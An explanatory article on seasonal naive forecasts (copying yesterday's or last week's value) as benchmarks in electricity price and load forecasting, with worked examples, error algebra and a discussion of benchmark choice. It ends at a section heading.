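# Seasonal naive forecasts as benchmarks: why repeating yesterday or last week is hard to beat

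## What is a seasonal naive forecast, and why do forecasters compare models with it?

A seasonal naive forecast predicts that a quantity will repeat the value it had one cycle earlier. The forecast for next January's sales is last January's sales. The forecast for the price of electricity at 7 p.m. tomorrow is the price at 7 p.m. today, or the price at the same hour a week before. Forecasters use "seasonal" for any pattern that recurs at a fixed interval, so a season can be a day, a week or a year. The method is "naive" because it involves no estimation. It requires only a record of past values and a decision about how far back to look.

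Some people use the seasonal naive rule as their actual forecast, and according to the textbook section *Some simple forecasting methods*, a method this simple is sometimes the best one available. More often the rule serves as a benchmark, a reference forecast whose errors forecasters compare with those of a more elaborate model. Much of the evidence on how it performs as a benchmark comes from electricity, where prices and consumption follow strong daily and weekly cycles.

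### The formula, on five invented prices

Write T for the time of the latest observation, h for the number of steps ahead, and m for the length of the cycle, counted in observations. With y for an observed value and ŷ for a forecast, the seasonal naive forecast is

ŷ(T + h) = y(T + h − m(k + 1)), where k is the whole-number part of (h − 1)/m.

The formula goes back k + 1 whole cycles from the target time, to the most recent observation from the same point in the cycle. With hourly data, m is 24 for a daily cycle and 168 for a weekly one. Quarterly figures, such as the Australian beer production in *Some simple forecasting methods*, have m = 4.

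The table below shows invented prices, in euros per megawatt-hour, for five hours of the day. The latest available price is for hour 24 on Tuesday, and the task is to forecast Wednesday's prices.

| Hour | Wednesday last week | Average Wednesday, past two years | Tuesday | Wednesday (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 | 45 | 38 | 40 |
| 8 | 85 | 88 | 78 | 84 |
| 13 | 50 | 55 | 30 | 34 |
| 19 | 110 | 105 | 98 | 104 |
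| 24 | 60 | 62 | 55 | 56 |

Hour 19 on Wednesday is 19 steps after the latest observation, so k is 0. With m = 24, the formula uses the value from hour 19 on Tuesday, so the forecast is 98. With m = 168, it uses the value from hour 19 on the previous Wednesday, so the forecast is 110. The actual value was 104, so both forecasts are off by 6. For hour 19 on Thursday, forecast from the same starting point, h is 43 and, with m = 24, k is 1. The formula now goes back two days and gives Tuesday's 98 again. A seasonal naive forecast repeats the last complete cycle, however far ahead the target is.

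The daily rule copies the value from the same hour of the previous day, and the weekly rule copies the value from the same hour one week earlier. Researchers who work on electricity prices often use a hybrid rule, which applies the weekly rule to Saturday, Sunday and Monday and the daily rule to the other days.

To compare forecasts over many hours, a forecaster needs a single measure of error. A common one is the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.

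MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

On the invented Wednesday, the daily rule misses by 2, 6, 4, 6 and 1 euros, for an MAE of 3.8 euros. The weekly rule has an MAE of 5.8 euros. It does worse because of hour 13, when the price fell on Tuesday (because of sunshine, say) and stayed low on Wednesday, which the price from a week earlier doesn't reflect.

### The plain naive forecast and climatology

Two other simple references are easy to confuse with the seasonal naive forecast. The plain naive forecast repeats the last observed value, whatever point of the cycle it came from. In the table that value is 55, the price for the last hour of Tuesday, so the plain naive forecast is 55 for both the middle of the night and the evening peak. Its MAE is 23.0. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* explains that the plain naive forecast always lags behind the cycle on a strongly seasonal series. The plain version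 is the natural choice for a series with no obvious daily or weekly pattern, such as a share index.

The other reference is the long-run seasonal average, which meteorologists call climatology, the mean of many past values from the same point in the cycle. In the table it has an MAE of 7.4. Ziel and Weron (2018), in *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures*, used a version of it as one of their two simple benchmarks. They calculated a separate mean for each of the 168 hours of the week from the preceding 730 days, so each forecast averages roughly 104 past prices, whereas a seasonal naive forecast uses one.

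If prices rose last month, a copied value reflects the rise at once, while an average over two years barely moves. But a copied value also carries over the effect of any one-off event in that hour, such as a power station failure, which an average over 104 weeks dilutes. *Low-hanging fruit* makes the same point about the plain naive forecast, whose readiness to change can look like adaptability or mere variance, depending on the setting. The ranking in the invented table therefore doesn't show which seasonal reference is better, since other numbers would put the weekly rule or the average first. The plain naive forecast, though, would do badly on almost any set of prices with that daily shape.

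### What the forecaster knows, and when

The forecast origin is the moment when someone makes the forecast, which can use only information available by then. The horizon is the time from the origin to the hour being forecast. Both matter a lot for electricity because European markets set prices in an unusual way.

Most of the research concerns the day-ahead market, where an auction today sets the price for each delivery period of tomorrow. (Intraday markets, which let traders adjust their positions afterwards, carry only 3 to 20% of the volume in Europe, according to Weron (2025), in *IIF Lecture*.) Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022), in *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, explain that generators, large buyers and speculators submit day-ahead bids for all of tomorrow's delivery periods before a single deadline, which in 2022 was noon in most of the countries they list and 11 o'clock in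 Switzerland. For each period the exchange adds up the bids into a supply curve and a demand curve, and sets the price where the two cross. It publishes all 24 hourly prices together. Some markets trade in half-hours or quarter-hours instead, which gives 48 or 96 prices a day and changes m.

When a forecaster prepares a bid on Tuesday morning for Wednesday, all 24 of Tuesday's prices are already public, including those for Tuesday evening, because they were set in Monday's auction. The daily rule therefore works for every hour of Wednesday, and the example above could treat hour 24 on Tuesday as the latest observation. Maciejowska and colleagues calculate that the horizon in clock time runs from 12 to 14 hours for the first hour of Wednesday up to 36 to 38 hours for the last. In the price record, however, the latest known prices are only one day behind the prices being forecast.

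Electricity consumption, or load, is known only after it is measured, so at 10 on Tuesday morning a forecaster doesn't yet have the load for 7 that evening. Suppose the latest measurement is for hour 10 on Tuesday and the target is hour 19 on Wednesday. Then h is 33, k is 1, and the formula goes back 48 hours, to Monday. For hour 8 on Wednesday it goes back only 24 hours, because Tuesday's hour 8 has already been measured. A study that used Tuesday evening's load in a forecast made on Tuesday morning would be using data from the future, and its benchmark would probably look better than anything a real forecaster could have produced that morning.

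Another difference favours the models, which can use data that a seasonal naive forecast does not. By the time bidders prepare their forecasts, grid operators have generally published day-ahead forecasts of load and of wind and solar output. A model can use these as covariates, which are inputs other than past prices.

### Why a model's error needs something beside it

An average error is hard to interpret without a reference. In *ARIMA Models to Predict Next-Day Electricity Prices*, for example, Contreras, Espínola and colleagues (2003) fitted ARIMA models, standard statistical models that predict a series from its own past values and past errors, to hourly prices from 2000 in mainland Spain and California. In Spain, the daily errors were around 5% for a week in May and 8% for a week in August, and the average across all eleven weeks studied was about 10%. In California, the average error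 was about 5% for a calm week in April, but about 11% when two later weeks were included, from the period of volatile prices that ended in the market's collapse.

Contreras and colleagues considered a 10% error reasonable, partly because earlier work with neural networks had reported similar errors, such as about 10% for England and Wales and about 15% for the Australian state of Victoria. But those figures come from other markets and periods, and a quiet market is easier to forecast by any method. Even in their own study, the error for California was twice as high in some weeks as in others. The paper doesn't give the error from simply copying old prices over the same fourteen weeks, so readers can't tell whether 10% is a large improvement on copying or no improvement at all.

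A seasonal naive forecast makes a good benchmark partly because it leaves researchers few choices. Two researchers who use the same data, cycle and forecast origin will get identical forecasts. The long-run average is nearly as simple, but it depends on how many years are included. A regression involves many more choices, so a researcher who wants a new method to look good can compare it with a carelessly fitted regression.

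Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) complained that research on electricity price forecasting arguably lacked a rigorous way of evaluating new methods. Researchers often tested them on data that nobody else could obtain, over short periods and in a single market, and rarely compared them with well-established alternatives. A naive benchmark fixes only part of this, because it shows whether a method improves on copying past values but not whether it improves on the best existing model.

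Comparing a model with a naive forecast is also not much help if the test period is short. The test period is the stretch of time over which the forecaster measures errors, and each forecast must be made without using the outcome it predicts. Ziel and Weron fitted each model on 730 days of prices, forecast the next day, then moved the window forward by a day and refitted the model. They repeated this over 1,459 days for eleven European price series and over 352 days for one American series. Their results are therefore much less likely to depend on a lucky stretch than those of Contreras and colleagues, who tested over fourteen weeks.

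### From weather to electricity

Meteorologists compared forecasts with simple references long before electricity forecasters did. Two of their standard references are persistence, which is the plain naive forecast that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's, and climatology, which is the historical average for the time of year. In meteorology, a forecast has skill only if it is more accurate than such a reference. Someone who predicts a dry day every day in a desert will nearly always be right but has no skill in this sense. The same method can have skill in one place or season and none in another, because the reference is harder to beat in some conditions. The seasonal naive forecast combines features of both references, using a recent value as persistence does and following the seasonal cycle as climatology does.

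By the 1980s, before electricity price forecasting existed as a field, meteorologists had a technical literature on how to score forecasting skill. Maciejowska and colleagues date the start of electricity price forecasting to the early 1990s, when Britain and the Scandinavian countries opened their power sectors to competition and there were market prices to forecast.

Ziel and Weron say the hybrid rule "most likely" first appeared in that field in a 2002 paper by Francisco Nogales and colleagues. They also credit that paper and a 2005 one by Antonio Conejo and colleagues with observing that forecasting methods fail to beat the rule surprisingly often when they haven't been carefully calibrated, or fitted to past data. Ziel and Weron don't give a count, so the observation is closer to a warning from experienced practitioners than to a measured failure rate.

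Nogales and Conejo also co-wrote, with two others, the ARIMA study of Spain and California, which has no naive comparison. The journal printed that study in August 2003 but had received the manuscript in October 2001, so the omission is weak evidence of whether the group was making such comparisons by 2002.

One could easily go from this warning about careless calibration to the much stronger claim that a model is not worth using if it loses to a seasonal naive forecast. On that view, a forecaster should discard any model whose average error over the test period is larger than the error from copying yesterday or last week.

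## Why is repeating yesterday or last week so accurate?

A model that loses to copying a past value isn't necessarily worthless, because copying is often less crude than it looks. A short calculation shows that when unusually high or low values tend to last, copying comes within a few percent of the best linear forecast from the same past value. A forecaster who has to fit a model to data can easily lose that small advantage.

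### A pattern and a deviation

Think of each observation as the sum of a fixed seasonal pattern, s, and a deviation from it, d:

y(t) = s(t) + d(t)

The pattern is the normal value for that point in the cycle, and the deviation is the actual value minus the normal one. In the invented prices above, the normal price for hour 13 on a Wednesday was 55 euros and the actual price was 34, so the deviation was −21. Suppose the deviations average zero, their variance (the average of their squares) is V, and the correlation between a deviation and the one a cycle earlier is r. Deviations repeat exactly if r is 1, while yesterday's deviation doesn't help predict today's if r is 0.

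The error of the seasonal naive forecast is the new value minus the old one. Both contain the same s, because they come from the same point in the cycle, so it drops out:

y(t) − y(t − m) = d(t) − d(t − m)

Much of the rule's accuracy comes from this cancellation. Prices can swing between 40 euros and more than 100 within a day, and a model has to estimate that shape, with a separate level for each hour and probably for weekends too. Copying past prices reproduces the shape, however complicated, without anyone having to describe it.

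The remaining error is the difference between two deviations, d(t) − d(t − m). Its square is d(t)² + d(t − m)² − 2d(t)d(t − m). On average, each squared term is V and the product d(t)d(t − m) is rV, so the mean squared error of the naive forecast is 2V(1 − r).

If someone knows the true seasonal average and uses it as the forecast, the error is d(t) and the mean squared error is V.

A forecaster could also start from the seasonal average and add some fraction w of the last deviation, which gives the forecast s(t) + w·d(t − m). The same expansion as before gives a mean squared error of

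V(1 − 2wr + w²)

With w = 1 this is the naive forecast, and with w = 0 it is the seasonal average. The error is smallest, at V(1 − r²), when w equals r, and no other linear formula based on that one past value does better. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, write this best forecast as r times the past value plus (1 − r) times the average. If r is 0.7, yesterday's price was 98 euros and the normal price is 105, the forecast is about 100 euros.

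| Correlation r | Seasonal naive | True seasonal average | Best blend | Share of the naive error that the blend removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00V | V | 1.00V | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.00V | V | 0.75V | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.60V | V | 0.51V | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.20V | V | 0.19V | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.10V | V | 0.0975V | 2.5% |

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, noted that more than 30 years earlier meteorologists had worked out when climatology is more accurate than persistence and when it is less accurate, and had shown that a blend of the two is more accurate than either. Murphy was surprised that these results had had so little effect on how people checked forecasts.

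### How much room is left for improvement

The naive forecast beats even the true seasonal average when r exceeds 0.5. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) gives the same threshold for its weather models. When the correlation between forecast and observed departures from the climate average falls to 0.5, the model is no more accurate than the average. The algebra is the same because a realistic weather forecast varies as much as the weather does, just as a copied value varies as much as the value it predicts. At zero correlation, the naive forecast has twice the mean squared error of the average, so its root-mean-square error is 41% larger.

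When the correlation is high, even the best linear correction improves very little on the naive forecast. Dividing V(1 − r²) by 2V(1 − r) gives (1 + r)/2, the fraction of the naive forecast's squared error that remains after the correction. The correction removes 25% of the squared error at r = 0.5 but only 5% at r = 0.9. If the errors follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is proportional to the square root of the mean squared error, so it falls by only about 13% and 2.5%.

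Suppose r is 0.9 and prices typically deviate from normal by 20 euros, so V is 400. The naive forecast then has a root-mean-square error of 8.94 euros, and the best blend has one of 8.72 euros. A forecaster who knew the seasonal pattern and the correlation perfectly would therefore reduce their error by 22 cents.

The correlation usually falls as the copied value gets older, which weakens the case for copying it. *North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model* (Griffies and Bryan, 1995) gives the example of a simulated ocean current whose deviations fade with a time constant of five years. The squared error from repeating the starting value reaches half of the variance V after 1.4 years, compared with 1.7 years for the best blend of that value and the average. The gap is wider at three quarters of V, which the two errors reach after 2.4 and 3.5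 years.

The same arithmetic applies to electricity prices. If price deviations shrink by an average of 10% a day, r is 0.9 over one day but only about 0.48 over a week. The daily rule would then have a squared error of 0.20V and the weekly rule 1.04V, slightly worse than forecasting the true average. This doesn't settle which rule to use, because real prices also differ between weekdays and weekends, which favours the weekly rule. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model*, a 2024 paper on a weather model that combines physics with machine learning, avoids relying on a single benchmark by counting a forecast as useful only if it beats both persistence and climatology.

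### Why unusual prices tend to last

Electricity prices often depart from their normal level because of something that lasts longer than a day, such as expensive gas, a power station shut for repairs or a cold spell. Yesterday's price already includes the effects of these causes, even those nobody has measured, so copying it carries them into the forecast. A regression that used only the hour, the weekday and the month would miss them. To include them, the forecaster would need data on each cause and a decent estimate of its effect.

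Suppose a power station fails, which raises the 7 p.m. price by 12 euros until the repair, and nothing else changes. If the outage lasts 21 days, the daily rule is wrong on the first day and again on the day after the outage ends, when it copies the previous day's higher price. The weekly rule is wrong on 14 days, seven at the start of the outage and seven after the repair, and the long-run average is wrong on all 21 days of the outage.

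If the outage lasts only one day, the daily rule is still wrong twice but the average is wrong only once. They tie when the outage lasts two days. This matches the r = 0.5 threshold, because for rare disturbances of equal size that each last L days, the correlation from one day to the next is about (L − 1)/L, which is 0 for one day and 0.5 for two. So the daily rule beats the long-run average when price disturbances typically last more than two days.

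A forecaster can get the same benefit in a regression by including yesterday's price as an input. The regression can still do worse than copying, because the forecaster has to estimate its weights and the estimates may be off. With the best weights it would do at least as well, since it could give yesterday's price a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0.

### What it costs to estimate a model

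The best blend uses the true r and the true seasonal average. A forecaster knows neither and has to estimate both from past data, along with a coefficient for every other input. Noise in those data causes some error in each estimate, and these errors carry over into the forecasts.

Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order Selection for Same-Realization Predictions in Autoregressive Processes*, give the standard approximation for models that predict a series from its own past values. With k coefficients estimated from N observations, the mean squared error is roughly

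σ² + (k/N)σ² + misfit

Here σ² is the variance of the noise that no such model could predict, and the misfit is the error from using too simple a formula. Adding coefficients reduces the misfit but raises k/N. The approximation assumes a long record from a series whose behaviour doesn't change, so for a short record or an unstable market it probably understates the error added by estimating the coefficients.

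A seasonal naive forecast has k = 0, so its only disadvantage is misfit. It gives the last deviation a weight of 1 when the best weight is r, which increases the mean squared error by V(1 − r)², or only 0.01V when r = 0.9.

If r = 0.9, σ² is 0.19V. Suppose a forecaster fits a regression for the 7 p.m. price to 100 past days, with ten coefficients (a constant, yesterday's price and eight useless inputs). Estimation adds 10/100 × 0.19V, or 0.019V, for a total error of 0.209V. The naive forecast's error is 0.200V, so the regression is less accurate even though it contains the correct relationship. With 365 days of data, the regression's error would be about 0.195V, which is roughly half of the possible improvement over the naive forecast. With the 730 days that Ziel and Weron used, it would be about 0.193V.

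More generally, the fitted model is less accurate than the naive forecast when k/N is larger than (1 − r)/(1 + r). At r = 0.9, the threshold is one coefficient for every 19 observations. At r = 0.5, fitting can improve accuracy much more, so the threshold rises to one for every three. Methods that shrink unhelpful coefficients towards zero add less estimation error than a simple count of their inputs suggests.

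Economists run into the same problem when they compare a small model with a larger one that contains it. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, point out that if the extra inputs are useless, the larger model should be expected to do worse. The small model correctly sets their coefficients to zero, while the larger model uses noisy estimates of them. In their simulations of one-step forecasts with useless extra inputs, a conventional test that should have wrongly favoured the larger model about 10% of the time typically did so less than 1% of the time.

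A narrow loss to a simpler forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model's inputs are irrelevant. Clark and West correct for this by subtracting the average squared difference between the two sets of forecasts from the larger model's average squared error. The correction helps researchers test whether the inputs contain any useful information, but it is less help to a trader who has to bid tomorrow and will bear the uncorrected error.

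Estimation error is easy to confuse with the effects of other handicaps. Bhatia, Devendrababu and Ganguly (2026), in *Seasonal and Quantum-Inspired Models for Neutron-Monitor Time-Series Forecasting*, compared the daily rule with several neural networks on hourly neutron counts from a monitoring station in Slovakia. One of the networks had the lowest error, but they describe the daily rule as "remarkably competitive". The networks had to predict the next ten hours from only the previous 20. For the first four of those ten hours, the daily rule copied a value older than anything in the networks' input. The short input window may explain some of the rule's good performance against the networks.

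### When the naive forecast is the best possible

On one kind of series, no amount of data would help a forecaster to beat the rule. A seasonal random walk follows the equation

y(t) = y(t − m) + z(t)

where z is noise with an average of zero that nobody can predict. R Documentation's *RW {fable}*, a manual page for forecasting software, gives this as the model behind the seasonal naive method, with independent, normally distributed noise. Since the best guess for z is always zero, the best forecast is the value one cycle ago. *Low-hanging fruit* cites this as the statistical justification for the rule. Any coefficient that a forecaster estimates on such a series can only add error.

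Unlike in the earlier set-up, prices have no fixed pattern to return to. An unusually high price at 7 p.m. becomes the new expected price for that hour, and an average over the past two years includes levels that no longer apply. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, describes long-range random-walk forecasts as similar to forecasts of the historical mean, except that they are always "re-anchored" on the last observed value. Errors also keep growing as the forecast looks further ahead. If the noise has variance σ², the squared error of the naive forecast is σ² one cycle ahead, 2σ² two cycles ahead and so on, whereas with a fixed pattern it levels off at 2V once the correlation has faded.

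A forecaster can check how close a series is to a seasonal random walk by subtracting from each value the one a cycle earlier, which is called seasonal differencing. According to Penn State's course notes *Seasonal Models*, differencing can remove a seasonal random walk. If the remaining differences look like pure noise and no available data help to predict them, the forecaster has nothing to gain over copying the value from a cycle earlier.

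Hourly electricity prices can't follow this model exactly. With m = 24 and independent noise, it gives each hour of the day a separate random walk, so the 3 a.m. price could drift far above the 7 p.m. price. Real prices in neighbouring hours tend to move together, because an outage or a cold evening affects several of them. But over a single day, a random walk is hard to distinguish from a deviation that fades by a few percent, and repeating yesterday's prices is close to optimal for either.

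### When the rule is easy to beat

If deviations from the seasonal pattern are unrelated from one cycle to the next, copying the last cycle's value only adds that value's noise to the forecast. Averaging the values from the same point in the last n cycles gives an expected squared error of V(1 + 1/n), where V is the variance of the deviations. The naive forecast uses one cycle, so its squared error is 2V. Averaging four cycles reduces this by more than a third, to 1.25V, without any model.

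Averaging can also increase the error. If r is 0.9 and the correlation fades steadily with each further cycle, the four-cycle average has a squared error of about 0.33V, against 0.20V for the latest value alone. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) shows the same trade-off for sunshine: persistence works better at short horizons, while a forecast close to the long-run average works better at longer ones.

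Trends cause a different kind of error. If sales grow by g every year, a forecast that copies last January's sales is too low by g on average, which adds g² to the mean squared error. Adding the average past increase, known as drift, to the copied value removes most of this error and requires estimating only one number. For electricity prices, the trend from one day to the next is usually too small to need this correction.

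Sometimes a single past value leaves out useful information. Griffies and Bryan also considered a fading oscillation with a period of 33 years, for which it helps to know whether the current is strengthening or weakening as well as how strong it is. The squared error of a forecast that uses both reaches half of V after 7.2 years, compared with 4.4 years for persistence. The (1 + r)/2 limit doesn't apply here because it covers only forecasts made from one past value.

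Covariates can also get past that limit, and in electricity they are probably the most promising way to do it. Wind pushes prices down, so if today is calm and tomorrow will be windy, a wind forecast provides information about tomorrow's price that today's price doesn't. Suppose again that V is 400, of which 300 comes from slow causes with a day-to-day correlation of 0.95 and 100 comes from wind that is unrelated from one day to the next. The daily rule has a squared error of 230. The slow causes contribute 30 of this, and the other 200 comes from copying today's wind effect and missing tomorrow's.

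Blending today's price with the seasonal average lowers the squared error only slightly, to about 197. If the forecaster instead removes today's wind effect from today's price and adds the effect expected tomorrow, which is predicted with a squared error of 20, the overall squared error falls to 50 and the root-mean-square error falls from 15.2 euros to 7.1. Real gains depend on how good the wind forecast is and how well the forecaster can estimate wind's effect on prices, which only tests on actual markets can show.

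All these calculations assume that the copied value has the same normal level as the value being forecast. Copying Sunday's price to predict Monday's breaks that assumption because offices and factories reopen on Monday. If the normal Monday price is 15 euros higher, the difference adds 225 to the squared error. With V at 400 and r at 0.9, the daily rule's squared error rises from 80 to 305.

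## Which repetition rule should be the benchmark?

The weekly rule avoids copying Sunday's prices for Monday, but it has to use older prices to do so. Write r₁ for the correlation between price deviations one day apart, r₇ for the correlation seven days apart, and g for the gap between the normal Sunday price and the normal Monday price. On a Monday, the daily rule has a mean squared error of 2V(1 − r₁) + g² and the weekly rule has one of 2V(1 − r₇). The weekly rule is therefore more accurate only if

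g² > 2V(r₁ − r₇)

If V is 400 and deviations shrink by 10% a day, r₁ is 0.9 and r₇ is about 0.48, so the weekly rule is more accurate only when the gap exceeds about 18 euros. With the 15-euro gap in the example above, the daily rule is more accurate even on a Monday, with a squared error of 305 against 417 for the weekly rule. With a 30-euro gap, the daily rule's error would be 980. From Tuesday to Friday the gap between one day and the next is usually small, and the daily rule's error is about 80, against 417 for the weekly one.

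### The candidates

Write y(d, i) for the value on day d in hour i.

| Rule | Forecast for hour i of day d |
|---|---|
| Daily | y(d − 1, i) |
| Weekly | y(d − 7, i) |
| Hybrid | y(d − 7, i) on Saturday, Sunday and Monday; y(d − 1, i) on other days |
| Average of recent days | mean of y(d − 1, i), y(d − 2, i), …, y(d − N, i) |
| Average of same weekdays | mean of y(d − 7, i), y(d − 14, i), …, y(d − 7N, i) |
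| Blend | α·y(d − 1, i) + (1 − α)·y(d − 7, i) |

The hybrid rule repeats prices from a week earlier only on the three days that follow a different kind of day. Ziel and Weron also tried the plain daily and weekly rules on their 12 price series and found both less accurate than the hybrid, though they don't report by how much. The hybrid's weakness is that it forecasts Monday from week-old prices, even though Friday's are only three days old. Miriyev, Contu and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Modelling Approaches for Forecasting Energy Spot Prices*, a report from a student workshop, addressed this by averaging prices from the previous Friday and Monday. They judged the result mainly by plotting it against actual prices, which doesn't establish that averaging is more accurate.

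An average over a week or a month dilutes one-off events, as the two-year average does, but adapts much faster. Kychkin and Chasparis (2024), in *AI-Powered Predictions for Electricity Load in Prosumer Communities*, compared an average of recent days with an average of same weekdays on the combined load of three residential buildings in Upper Austria during 2016. The recent-day average had a root-mean-square error of 62% of the mean load, against 73% for the same-weekday average. In a handful of homes, the residents' recent behavior seems to matter more than the day of the week. The recent-day average was also slightly more accurate than a neural network they trained.

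A blend works well when the daily and weekly rules make opposite errors. On the invented Wednesday in the first table, Tuesday's prices were too low in all five hours and the previous Wednesday's were too high. With α at 0.5, the blend has an MAE of 2.0 euros, compared with 3.8 for the daily rule and 5.8 for the weekly rule. If both rules err in the same direction, as they would on the first day of a cold spell, the blend's error falls between their two errors.

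Unlike the other three rules, the averages need a value for N and the blend needs one for α, which gives a researcher some room to pick values that make the benchmark easier to beat.

### Which values exist at the deadline

How far back a rule has to reach depends on the forecast deadline. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) tests models live on European electricity markets. It runs every model at 11:30 each morning, half an hour before the day-ahead auction closes. The models then have all of today's prices but measured load only up to 10:30, so a daily rule for tomorrow evening's load has to repeat the load from 48 hours earlier, as in the earlier example.

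*Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Ziel, 2021) describes a competition to predict a city's load. The data stopped at about 8 a.m., and entrants had to forecast all of the next day, 17 to 40 hours ahead. Only eight of the 24 hours therefore had a load value from exactly one day earlier. In one group of models, Ziel used the previous day's load as an input for those eight hours and dropped it for the other sixteen.

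Copying the value from two days ago instead of yesterday adds more error than the older data alone would, because it mixes up working days and weekends more often. A one-day copy does this twice a week, on Saturday and Monday, while a two-day copy does it four times, because Saturday copies Thursday, Sunday copies Friday, Monday copies Saturday and Tuesday copies Sunday. A hybrid rule for load would therefore need to use last week's value on Tuesdays too, at least for the later hours.

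The problem disappears if the forecaster can wait until the end of the day. Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, predicted the consumption of a university building in Delft for the 24 hours starting at 11 p.m. UTC, so both the daily and weekly rules had a value to copy for every hour. A forecast made this late can be used to schedule a building's heating but not to bid in a noon auction.

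Yesterday's prices are also not always available. In India, a day-ahead forecaster has to decide before the previous day's real-time trading has finished, so *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses real-time prices from two, three and seven days earlier. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026), a study of battery trading, also uses prices at least two days old in its naive benchmarks, because intraday trading sessions for different delivery hours overlap and a one-day lag would include future prices.

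The better rule can also differ between prices and load in the same weeks. Over EnergyBench's first 32 days, in October and early November 2026, the daily rule's error was 48% of the weekly rule's on prices but 191% on load. Load follows the working week closely, so the weekly rule suits it, and the missing afternoon values may have made the daily rule even worse. For wind power, where there is no reason to expect a weekly cycle, the daily rule's error was 63% of the weekly rule's. These figures come from one autumn month, and Genov and colleagues warn that EnergyBench's standings may change with the season.

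### Holidays, clock changes and quarter-hours

Suppose a public holiday falls on a Wednesday and electricity use drops to the level of a Sunday. The daily and weekly rules both miss the drop. The daily rule then forecasts the same low use for Thursday, and the weekly rule forecasts it for the following Wednesday, although both are ordinary days.

With the hybrid rule, the damage from a holiday depends on the weekday it falls on. The rule never copies a Friday holiday, because Saturday's forecast comes from the previous Saturday and the next Friday's comes from the Thursday before it. But a Monday holiday spoils three forecasts: those for the holiday itself, Tuesday and the following Monday. The daily rule handles a Monday holiday surprisingly well, because Sunday is a good guide to it. The error the rule normally makes on Monday moves to Tuesday.

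A forecaster with a calendar could copy the last Sunday for a holiday and skip holidays when copying values for ordinary days. This requires more decisions, such as how to treat regional holidays or the Friday after a Thursday holiday, so two researchers might no longer get identical forecasts.

Ziel had no holiday calendar because the competition's organisers kept the city's identity secret. He identified likely holidays by eye, estimated their effects with a regression, and removed those effects from the load record before training his forecasting models. He points out that handling holidays properly can improve forecasts for ordinary days too. One reason is that a model that uses past load would otherwise carry the holiday's low values into later forecasts, much as a copying rule does.

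If the benchmark ignores holidays, a model that receives a holiday calendar has an easy advantage on a few days of the year. Reporting errors separately for those days shows how much of the model's overall advantage comes from them. Vasulkar and colleagues did this with TimesFM 3.0, Google's foundation model for forecasting, which is pretrained on many datasets so that it needs no training on the building itself. Adding calendar, weather and other inputs improved its holiday forecasts but made its workday and weekend forecasts slightly worse, so the overall error barely changed.

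Clock changes are a smaller problem but are easy to get wrong in code. After the clocks change, a program that goes back 168 hours copies from the wrong clock hour for a week, and one that goes back 24 hours does so for a day. Looking up the same clock time on the earlier date avoids this, but it still leaves one hour with nothing to copy after the spring change and one hour with two candidates after the autumn change. Ziel and Weron filled the missing March hour by interpolation and averaged the two October values.

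European day-ahead prices also changed from hourly to quarter-hourly for delivery from 1 October 2025, except in Ireland (SDAC, 2025). SDAC, the Single Day-Ahead Coupling, links Europe's national auctions. Each hour now has four separate prices, so the cycle length m is 96 for the daily rule and 672 for the weekly rule. Days when the clocks change have 92 or 100 prices.

The new system began on 1 October 2025, so the daily rule had no quarter-hourly price to copy until 2 October, and the weekly rule had none until 8 October. Datasets that span the change need a single resolution. In *PriceFM*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) converted everything from 2022 onwards to quarter-hours, although Austrian prices, for example, were hourly until October 2025.

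Errors from before and after the change from hourly to quarter-hourly prices aren't directly comparable. If a forecast misses the four quarters of an hour by +8, +2, −2 and −8 euros, its MAE is 5 euros on quarter-hourly prices and zero on the hourly average. Averaging the four prices can lower the MAE but never raise it, so the same rule will tend to look worse on quarter-hourly data even if the market is no harder to predict.

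### Why the ranking of models stays the same

For electricity prices, Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, consider the weekly rule "arguably the best choice". It is easier to compute than the hybrid rule and, unlike the daily rule, it captures weekly effects. They also argue that the choice makes no difference to how models rank. They score a model by dividing its MAE by the naive forecast's MAE over the same period, so for any two models A and B

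(MAE_A / MAE_naive) ÷ (MAE_B / MAE_naive) = MAE_A / MAE_B

If forecast A has a lower score than forecast B with the weekly rule in the denominator, it also has a lower score with the daily rule or any other, because the naive forecast's error cancels when the two scores are compared.

This is exactly true for a single series, but it can fail when a study averages scores over several. Suppose model A has MAEs of 4 and 10 on two series, and model B has MAEs of 5 and 8. If the weekly rule's MAE is 10 on both series, the average scores are 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B, so B ranks first. If the daily rule's MAEs are 5 and 20, the averages are 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B, so A ranks first. Genov and colleagues avoid this in their published tables by using the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. The benchmark's errors then cancel when A and B are compared, and the two models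 tie under either rule.

Even on one series, the choice of rule can change the error a model has to beat. EnergyBench includes a model that uses only past values of the series and is built with LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. On prices, the model's error was 53% below the weekly rule's but less than 1% below the daily rule's. On load, the weekly rule was harder to beat. The model's error was 11% below the weekly rule's and 54% below the daily rule's.

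Genov and colleagues nevertheless use the weekly rule as their reference. They describe it as a common unit of comparison, not a measure of how hard a series is to forecast. Any fixed rule can serve as a unit, but a claim that a model has halved the error of a naive forecast depends heavily on which naive forecast was used.

### Holding the forecasts fixed and changing the reference

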